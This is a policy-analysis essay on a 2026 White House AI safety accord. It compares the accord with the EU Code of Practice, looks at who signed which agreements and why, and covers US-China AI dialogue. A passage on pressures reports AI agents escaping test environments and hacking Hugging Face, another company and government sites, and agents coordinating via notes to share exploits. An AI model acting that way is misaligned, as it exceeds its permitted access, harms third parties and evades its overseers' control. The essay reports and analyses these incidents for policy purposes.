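Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's signature came from its president, Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

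- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and *alignment* (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
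- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The layers resemble how companies oversee their accounts, but the safeguards behind them are much weaker. Financial auditors follow common standards, and regulators can punish both the auditor and the company. Business Standard points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no testing method. Each company can choose its own evaluator and decide whether to publish the results, and the text specifies no penalties (Business Today's *Trump's AI push*). A company that disliked one evaluator's findings could hire another the following year without explaining why.

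The board committee may also have limited power. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its independent directors can question him but cannot easily overrule him. The committee would be a stronger check at a company where no single person can replace the board.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could fill some of these gaps. Whoever attends those meetings will influence what "independent" and "working" mean in practice.

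### The dates set in December

The Accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December 2026 the signatories met officials from the administration's AI task force and agreed on the dates in the table. CNA quotes the White House statement, as does *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

| Date | What is due | How firm the wording is |
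|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team, and an external auditor under contract | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | A roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor alignment | The companies "agreed" to announce these |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for internal controls | The companies "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | A meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | The companies "will aim to" hold one |

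Most of these dates are for setting up procedures. By the end of December, the companies need only announce when they will have the technical controls, which are the part of the Accord most likely to stop a model from breaking into someone's computer. The White House announced a date for hiring an auditor but none for completing an audit. It is unclear whether all six companies will share the same minimum standards or each will write its own.

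Still, the dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September. An outsider can find out in January whether a company has hired an auditor, and a company that has not will find it harder to claim that it is still working out the details. Hiring an auditor and convening a committee also remain inexpensive for companies of this size. Adopting the Accord will cost more if an auditor reports that a model's controls do not work and the company has to delay a release.

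### The pressures on the signatories

Between July and September, three of the six signatories disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. In the largest case, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers later traced the break-in back to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time, the agents came to share partial exploits and divide up the work.

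During a cybersecurity test at Meta, a contractor mistakenly gave the Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Anthropic reported four cases of its own. The week before the signing, it also emerged that OpenAI's agents had probed several US government websites, according to Népszava's *Trump nem húzza be a féket, és szuperintelligenciának nevezte át az AI-t* (roughly, "Trump won't hit the brakes, and has renamed AI super intelligence").

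The Accord's clause about models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways closely matches these incidents, and earlier pledges had nothing so specific, which is good evidence that the incidents shaped the text. The incidents do less to explain who signed, because Google, xAI and Nvidia also signed, and Mascellino does not list them among the companies that disclosed such incidents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the agency will probably compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Reuters reported on 30 September, the day after the signing, that an official had confirmed the inquiry, but Axios reported that it had been under way for weeks.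 The companies may therefore have known about it when they signed.

An investigation gives a company a reason to look responsible. It would be an external incentive to join the Accord only if signing made the investigation less likely or less severe, and there is no public evidence of a deal to that effect. The inquiry continued after the signing. Joining could increase a company's legal exposure, since the FTC has long treated broken public promises, such as those about privacy, as a deceptive practice. A signatory that announced an independent audit and then did not carry it out might face FTC action, although the Accord contains no penalty.

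On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a committee to oversee AI safety, Hindustan Times reported. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October. Its leaders warned companies that late notification of incidents and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Baker Botts reports that the task force will consider whether existing liability law can hold AI companies accountable for wrongdoing. The charter also proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to report breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

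Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026)). He expects the FTC or the Justice Department to handle any wrongdoing, and he and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead the working group on implementing the Accord (CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*).

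The task force did not yet exist at the time of signing, so it cannot explain the signatures, but it may help explain the December dates. Its 120 days end around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' last deadline, so the companies have a reason to show progress before it makes its recommendations. The threat is real but vague, since the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

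There had been little threat of legislation from Congress either. Its members proposed many AI bills in 2025, but none had become law by that December, according to Fortune (2025). In 2026 a bipartisan group proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. The White House proposed its own national framework, which would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted that framework by July.

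The outlook for federal legislation was changing by the time of the signing. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, said that week that Congress would eventually need to legislate on AI safety (Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*). Three days after the ceremony, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Congress under Democratic control. Democrats swept the midterm elections a month later. The result made new federal law more likely but not imminent, because the president can still veto a bill.

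Federal contracts are another possible source of pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which can also cost it business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

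The dispute shows that the administration was willing to use its buying power against a developer. However, it did so because Anthropic insisted on a safeguard, so the case does not show the government using contracts to promote oversight. It is also unclear whether the dispute influenced Anthropic's decision to sign the Accord seven months later. Anthropic had lost government business, which gave it more reason than most companies to repair the relationship, but it had also shown that it would accept heavy losses over a commitment it cared about. No published account reports that officials offered any company a contract for signing the Accord, or threatened to cancel one.

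### Pledges between rivals and the limits of antitrust law

Two of the signatories had already promised outside scrutiny without a government sponsor. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever other companies did. Altman replied that OpenAI would match it, and Musk posted that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* also had no government sponsor.

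The exchange took place 17 days before the ceremony and about two weeks before the state dinner at which Zuckerberg reportedly had his idea. Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore accepted outside evaluation before anybody could have offered them a reward for signing the Accord. The external auditor probably added little to what these two companies had already promised. Musk had endorsed the essay but made no such promise for xAI, so this argument does not apply to him or the other three signatories.

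Altman's reply is also some evidence against the most pessimistic coalition models. In the 20-party example, a party does better by staying out while others restrain themselves, yet OpenAI matched its rival within days, possibly because an evaluator costs a company relatively little and reassures its customers, so it had little reason to free-ride. Slowing down is much more expensive, and Amodei left that for coordination between companies and governments.

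Antitrust law is one reason companies cannot easily coordinate the pace of AI development by themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts could see a promise among rivals to delay their next models as a limit on output.

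A safety motive is a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition is itself harmful and held that such arguments belong before Congress. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

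The three steps in Amodei's essay therefore carry different legal risks. A company that brings in evaluators on its own has made no agreement with a rival. If another company then announces the same plan, a lawyer might look for a hidden agreement, but evaluators do not directly limit what either company sells. Coordinating the pace of development is far riskier. Asking the government to impose a slower pace is generally lawful, because antitrust law allows competitors to petition the government together.

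The Accord's signatories have agreed to develop joint standards. Such standards are usually acceptable under the rule of reason, but companies can also use them to exclude competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel conduit makers were not immune from antitrust law. Six large companies that wrote a safety standard only they could meet might face a similar complaint from smaller developers.

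Trump's signature does not by itself protect the companies from antitrust claims. The Supreme Court decided in 1940 that officials' informal approval of an agreement between competitors gives it no immunity. Congress can provide protection, as it did in the Defense Production Act. Under the Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow the required procedures have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Published accounts of the Accord do not mention any such arrangement.

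This gives a government an incentive it can offer at unusually low cost. A company that would like to slow down if its rivals did the same needs permission to make the agreement, not money from a sponsor. The protection would have to depend on the companies following the agreement, or they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. It would also not persuade a company that wants to keep racing.

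Andrew Ferguson would have a say as a vice chair of the task force. He also chairs the FTC, which is investigating the companies and shares responsibility for antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Baker Botts reports that he has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would act as a "moat" against competitors. A developer that proposed a joint slowdown would have to convince him that it was not seeking that kind of protection.

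### Why the companies may have signed

In the Accord, as Népszava translates it, the companies explain their agreement by saying they believe every company has a duty to develop its technology safely and in a way that builds trust among customers and the public. Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier promises make this explanation more believable in their case. For the others, the documents show only that they were willing to sign the statement. Their response when an auditor finds a problem will be much better evidence.

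The text, the circumstances and the signatories' remarks provide stronger evidence that the signatories wanted public trust. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology. The industry had just had a summer of embarrassing incidents, and NDTV describes widespread opposition to data centres and alarm about job losses. Companies that want to sell AI agents to businesses also have a financial reason to seek trust. In principle they could do so without a sponsor, although a White House ceremony attracts more attention than a company's blog post.

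Anthropic and OpenAI were probably not trying to head off binding law, since both wanted government rules. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules as recently as 9 September. Meta's motive is less clear. The idea reportedly came out of a conversation about regulation with one of the most powerful people in Congress, which is consistent with Meta hoping either to prevent a law or to shape it. If Zuckerberg was the main author and expected Congress to act eventually, he would have wanted it to start from a text he had helped write. Meta could have had either motive without a threat from the White House, which opposed new rules.

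None of the documents shows that the Accord's signatories meant to burden smaller firms. The Accord places no duty on companies that have not signed it, though its fixed costs could hurt smaller firms later if Congress turned the four layers into law or if large customers began to demand them. Nolan reports that some smaller developers do fear the unpublished August framework. They expect it to push customers towards "government-approved" models from the leading companies, because it appears to leave out *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download.

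Political favour is the explanation that would matter most to the question of outside incentives, but the documents contain the least information about it. As background, many technology executives had donated to Trump's inauguration fund and praised him at a White House dinner in September 2025, according to Axios' *Big Tech elite lavish praise on Trump at White House dinner* (2025). Fortune (2025) described companies at the time as seeking favourable regulation and government contracts. Meta also had a relationship with Trump to repair, having suspended him from Facebook and Instagram in 2021.

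This shows that the companies valued the president's goodwill, but they had been courting it for at least a year before the Accord. An executive who signed to please Trump might not have received or needed an explicit offer. In that case, even a full transcript of the lunch would not establish why the executive signed. Emails between the companies and the White House from the week before might, especially if a company raised a contract, an export licence or the FTC inquiry in them while deciding whether to sign.

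## Comparing which companies signed which agreements

Since 2023 the same few developers have been offered several agreements, and some signed one but not another. Comparing decisions by the same company reduces the problem of hidden motives, because a company's owners, size and attitude to safety usually change less from year to year than they differ between companies. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is especially useful for this comparison because, of the four main agreements with developers, it is the only one whose sponsor said publicly what a company would gain by signing.

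### What the EU offers for a signature

The AI Act binds every company that provides a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to document their models, adopt a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing *systemic risk*, must also address dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by August 2025.

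The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 as one way to meet these duties. It has three chapters. The transparency chapter supplies a standard form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, a company promises not to bypass paywalls when collecting training data and to keep its web crawlers off sites known for piracy. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, these companies must set criteria for acceptable risk, estimate when their models might exceed the highest risk levels, and maintain security measures and a plan for reducing the danger.

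In return, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies get if they prove compliance in other ways. To receive these benefits, providers must both "sign and adhere to the Code", as TechInformed quotes the Commission. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that declines to sign breaks no rule, but it can expect more inspections, according to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*.

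This is a fairly small reward, because a signatory still has to obey the Act and the Commission can still investigate it. Some in the industry doubted that signing would save any work. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said in a press release that the Code went beyond the Act and so put a heavier burden on signatories. Several members of the European Parliament complained instead that late changes had weakened the Code and narrowed the Act. One of them, Brando Benifei, said the providers had won "important concessions". If he is right, developers made the Code easier to adopt before they had to decide whether to sign.

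### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not fine anybody under these provisions. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to correct problems. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model in the EU or have it withdrawn. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also lists fines among the AI Office's powers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion, the maximum would be nearly $5 billion.

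The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said they included some developers of the most advanced models. She told Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the safety questions had not gone to every provider, because the Commission was already in close contact with some.

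The summer's hacking incidents were a harder case for the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about them before making them public, Commission officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September a spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, and that the Commission was building secure facilities to test them itself (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). By mid-October the AI Office was investigating both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, and lawyers disagree, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). If the Act does not cover this, the Commission has less to threaten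 developers with over such incidents.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports these questions and an open letter urging EU leaders to use the Commission's full powers, including fines and removal from the market. The letter also points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. A company that expected the Commission never to check those declarations would have little to fear from staying outside the Code.

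The Commission is also preparing for long investigations. Under draft rules, any of six kinds of investigative step would restart its five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

It is not yet clear that signing the Code brings lighter treatment. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three chapters, yet they are the two companies publicly known to have faced the most questions. But both had serious incidents to explain, so their experience is weak evidence of how the Commission treats a signatory that has had none. The requests about training data depended on what companies had published and whether they had talked to the AI Office, and a company could do both without signing.

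Refusing to sign the Code may also save a company less work than it appears to. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, concludes from the AI Office's first requests for information that the Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If he is right, a company that refuses must do much the same work and then explain why its own method is as good as the Code's.

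### Who signed what

The table covers nine large developers and three Chinese companies that made the Seoul commitments. Zhipu made them at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI did so later. The table distinguishes refusals from cases where a company had no model to make promises about, or where nothing public suggests that anyone invited it. "Not listed" means a company could have signed the Code as a provider of general-purpose models but was not on the Commission's list in September 2026.

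| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | No model released yet | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
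| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | Founder attended, did not sign |
| Nvidia | Signed in second round | Joined later | Not listed | Signed |
| Mistral (France) | No model released yet | Signed | Signed | No known invitation |
| Zhipu (China) | No known invitation | Signed | Not listed | No known invitation |
| MiniMax and 01.AI (China) | No known invitation | Joined later | Not listed | No known invitation |

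The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported that Nvidia, IBM and Adobe were among the eight companies in the second White House round. That round also included Canada's Cohere and Britain's Stability AI, so a developer did not have to be American to take part. Mistral and xAI were founded in 2023 and had not yet released a model when the second group signed that September.

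OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all the agreements, so we can't learn from them what would lead a company to refuse. The Chinese companies clearly could have signed two of the agreements, but they signed only the Seoul commitments. How much we can learn from Microsoft and Amazon depends largely on whether anyone asked them to sign the Accord.

All the clear cases of a company staying out involve the EU Code. The Code may look less popular than the other agreements partly because refusals to sign it are easier to see. It was open to any provider, and the Commission publishes a list of signatories. The sponsors of the other agreements announced the companies that had agreed, so a company that declined privately would not have appeared.

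No large developer left the Code when the European Commission's powers took effect. By September 2026, Meta had still not joined and xAI had still not signed the other two chapters. The number of full signatories on the Commission's list fell from 28 in April to 21 in September, as eight small organisations dropped off and one joined. Some of the eight may never have provided a general-purpose model. The start of enforcement was a weak test of whether the threat of it influences companies, because they had known the date for two years and could take it into account when they first decided whether to sign.

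### Meta's refusal and xAI's single chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He also argued that it would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on it. He criticised EU policy more broadly, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

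The Commission replied that Meta would have to show its compliance in some other way and could expect closer supervision. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* likewise reports that companies outside the Code would face stricter controls. On the same day as Meta's announcement, the Commission published guidance on how the Act applied to general-purpose models. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. This answered part of Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty, since signatories could be more confident that the regulator would accept what they did, but it did not address the complaint that the Code demanded too much.

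Other companies shared some of Meta's objections but signed. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Microsoft called for the Act to be simpler. A company's comments on the Code were therefore a poor guide to whether it would sign. Meta may have disliked the terms more than Google did, or it may have expected a public refusal to strengthen its bargaining position while the EU was considering changes to its digital rules.

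xAI signed the safety and security chapter and rejected the other two, accusing the Code of overreach. It must now show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta could have made the same choice. That it turned down the safety chapter too suggests that copyright was not its only objection, although it had signed the Seoul commitments, which asked for a similar kind of safety framework. A framework under the Code differs in that a regulator can examine it and use it in an investigation.

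### Does the size of the reward explain the pattern?

If the reward decided which companies signed, those with the most to gain from good relations with the EU's regulator would have been the most likely to sign. Mistral fits this pattern, because it is French and Europe is its home market. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, which the Code does not cover, and the three Chinese companies had little business in Europe when the Code came out. A promise of less paperwork in Europe mattered less to these companies.

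Meta is an exception because it did not sign, even though it had far more at stake than Mistral or Anthropic, which did. It has a very large European advertising business, and fines depend on worldwide turnover. Meta might have reasoned that it could afford the lawyers to prove compliance in its own way, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon could afford them too, and they signed.

Meta also signed the three agreements with no published reward and refused the only one with a published reward. An unpublished reward might explain this, if Meta valued President Trump's goodwill more than a lighter regulatory burden in the EU. But that explanation cannot be tested unless somebody measures the value of the goodwill separately, and it would still have to account for Meta's signature at Seoul, where the hosts had little to offer.

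### The cost and precision of the obligations

The burden of the obligations explains more. The Accord is a page or two long and has no penalties. The Code has three chapters of detailed measures, and a company that ignores them may breach a law that carries large fines. A developer that wants to look responsible while giving up as little as possible would prefer the Accord.

xAI provides the best evidence, because it accepted one chapter and rejected two others from the same sponsor at the same time. Neither its view of the EU nor its general relations with regulators can explain why it treated the chapters differently. The difference has to lie in what each chapter asked for or what each was worth. Legal certainty may be worth more for the safety duties, which are newer and vaguer than the duty to fill in a form, so reward and cost are still somewhat mixed together even here.

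Meta offers a second comparison. In July 2026 it agreed to sign a different voluntary code under the AI Act, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. This code had the same sponsor and promised the same benefits, less administration and more legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*. But its obligations were much narrower, and the drafters had made several of them optional since the first version. Meta had also announced its own approach to labelling in February 2024, according to its European policy chief (Reinisch (2026), *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*), so it had already done part of the work.

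This suggests that Meta does not refuse everything the EU proposes. However, the two decisions were a year apart. By the second, the AI Office was about to start enforcing the Act, and more than 180 organisations signed the labelling code, so a refusal would have been more conspicuous. Any of these changes, as well as the lighter obligations, might have affected Meta's decision.

Precision is harder to assess than cost. In the external incentives model, clear conditions are an advantage, but companies signed the Accord while its terms were still vague. A vague promise that no one can enforce is attractive because the company can decide later what it meant. Vagueness becomes a risk when the promise is backed by law, because a regulator may decide instead. Kaplan's objection to legal uncertainty therefore makes sense for the Code but would not for the Accord, even though the Accord's wording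 is far looser.

### The identity of the sponsor

Meta and Nvidia signed both White House agreements but not the EU Code, and xAI signed the Accord in full but only one of the Code's three chapters. A company may care more about pleasing its home government than a foreign one, and may also expect its home government to protect it from foreign regulators. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules aimed at American technology companies, which could have made the EU's threat of closer supervision seem less serious.

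The same protection was available to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all signed the Code. If Microsoft and Amazon were asked to sign the Accord, then a White House invitation did not guarantee a signature. Who sponsored an agreement could still matter to a company that was already close to refusing. But Meta later signed the labelling code, so the sponsor alone is unlikely to have determined its decisions.

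The Chinese companies' choices are the hardest to interpret. A Chinese developer may have found it easier to sign with Britain and South Korea, the sponsors at Seoul, than with the EU. But the Seoul commitments were also easier to meet, less precise and unenforceable, and signing them brought a little-known company international recognition. A business with few European customers had good reason to sign only the Seoul commitments, whatever it thought of the European Commission.

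### How much so few companies can tell us

The EU Code differs from the other three agreements in its sponsor, legal backing, level of detail, cost and published reward, so comparing Meta's decisions on the Code and the Accord cannot show which of these differences mattered. Adding more companies would not help, because every company faced the same four agreements. Separating the differences would require more agreements that differ in one respect at a time, which is why xAI's choice between chapters of the Code is more informative than the table's contrasts between Washington and Brussels.

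Some patterns in the table could also be chance. All eight American companies signed the full Code, the Accord, or both, which makes it look as if they were choosing between a European and an American sponsor. Three did not sign the full Code, and two did not sign the Accord. If the three had been picked at random from the eight, all of them would have been among the Accord's six signatories about 36% of the time (20 of the 56 possible ways to pick them).

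The decisions were also not independent, because companies knew what their rivals had announced. A refusal by a company as large as Meta might have encouraged others to hold out for better terms, but Google confirmed less than two weeks later that it would sign. Google may have seen an advantage in being more cooperative than Meta. If so, Meta's refusal made Google's signature more likely, and it would be a mistake to count the two decisions as separate tests of the EU's offer.

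## The record of agreements between states on AI, and of chips offered on conditions

States have also signed agreements with one another about the risks of AI. Over the same years, the United States has been deciding which countries may buy its most advanced chips, and on what conditions. Those conditions almost always concern something other than AI oversight, although chips would be an obvious reward for a government that accepted it.

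### What the agreements on risk cost and brought

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that they would keep working together to understand the danger. In return, they got a place at the summit and a role in the work that followed, such as the scientific reports that Yoshua Bengio chairs. They needed no further reward because they gave up little by signing. The declaration did not require any of them to test a model or pass a law.

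A government may refuse to sign a statement even when signing requires almost nothing of it. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and said too little about national security. A different text might have persuaded the British to sign, but probably not the Americans as well. The United States did sign the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, although its delegation rejected global governance of AI at that summit.

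The network of government AI safety institutes requires more of its members, who need staff able to test models. Nine countries and the EU launched it in November 2024. Its members run joint tests, compare methods, and have regular contact with the American and British institutes, which have tested some companies' models before release. Outsiders miss much of this, so the network offers a small version of the members-only benefit that Carraro and Siniscalco recommend for holding a coalition together. Kenya, a founding member, had no frontier developer to restrain but could learn from the others. In December 2025 the network took a new name without the word "safety". The United States has remained a member, so its objection to global rules does not extend to shared measurement.

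The Council of Europe's convention could place the greatest burden on a state, because it is the only one of these agreements that can bind its members. Albania, a candidate for EU membership, signed it the month after the EU ratified it. Albania may have been following the EU's lead, but the only evidence is the order of events.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards the Chinese government said that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).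 The article adds that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. But they signed nothing on AI at that summit, as Stan notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

The dialogue eventually came out of trade negotiations. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, lead their countries' economic talks, and their teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, says the two men set up the AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for trade consultations and held its first session during that round of talks. The talks also covered tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

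Xi's state visit to Washington followed immediately. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the same two steps, but uses "AI" where the White House uses "SI". CBS News reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

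A channel could be useful if something like the Hugging Face break-in crossed a border. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that AI agents inside the other's infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A stolen model, a cyberattack that used AI and a market crash might all qualify. In November The Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed only in principle to explore a notification system.

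The arrangement has required little of either government. Neither has to admit inspectors or restrain a developer. China did accept a narrower format than it had been advocating, but it did not have to give up the wider one. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the mechanism was closer to the American approach, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance but was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路* (roughly, "Does the AI cooperation mechanism lean towards the US approach?").

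Chinese state media and commentators say the United States asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). This account is flattering to China and may not be true. If it is, China was in a position to ask for something in return.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent raised expectations before the next meeting by saying in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He had earlier suggested that they could discuss how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from spreading to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).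 Shortly before the meeting, the talks had produced few tangible results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Daily Jagran (2026) reported that Trump told the assembled leaders "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". According to China's account of the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate more closely on AI safety risks. These positions can be reconciled, because an arrangement between two governments is not global regulation. Fox News reported the same day that Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

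Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, and calls the announcement a new move from a president who had argued that regulation would help China. Before the September summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China did too (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

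The understanding on military AI is even less firm. Bessent described it in a television interview, but no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how it would work. Bessent also gave two different rules, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that the technology should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A missile defence system that fired without waiting for an operator would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.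 The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but it specified the decision it covered.

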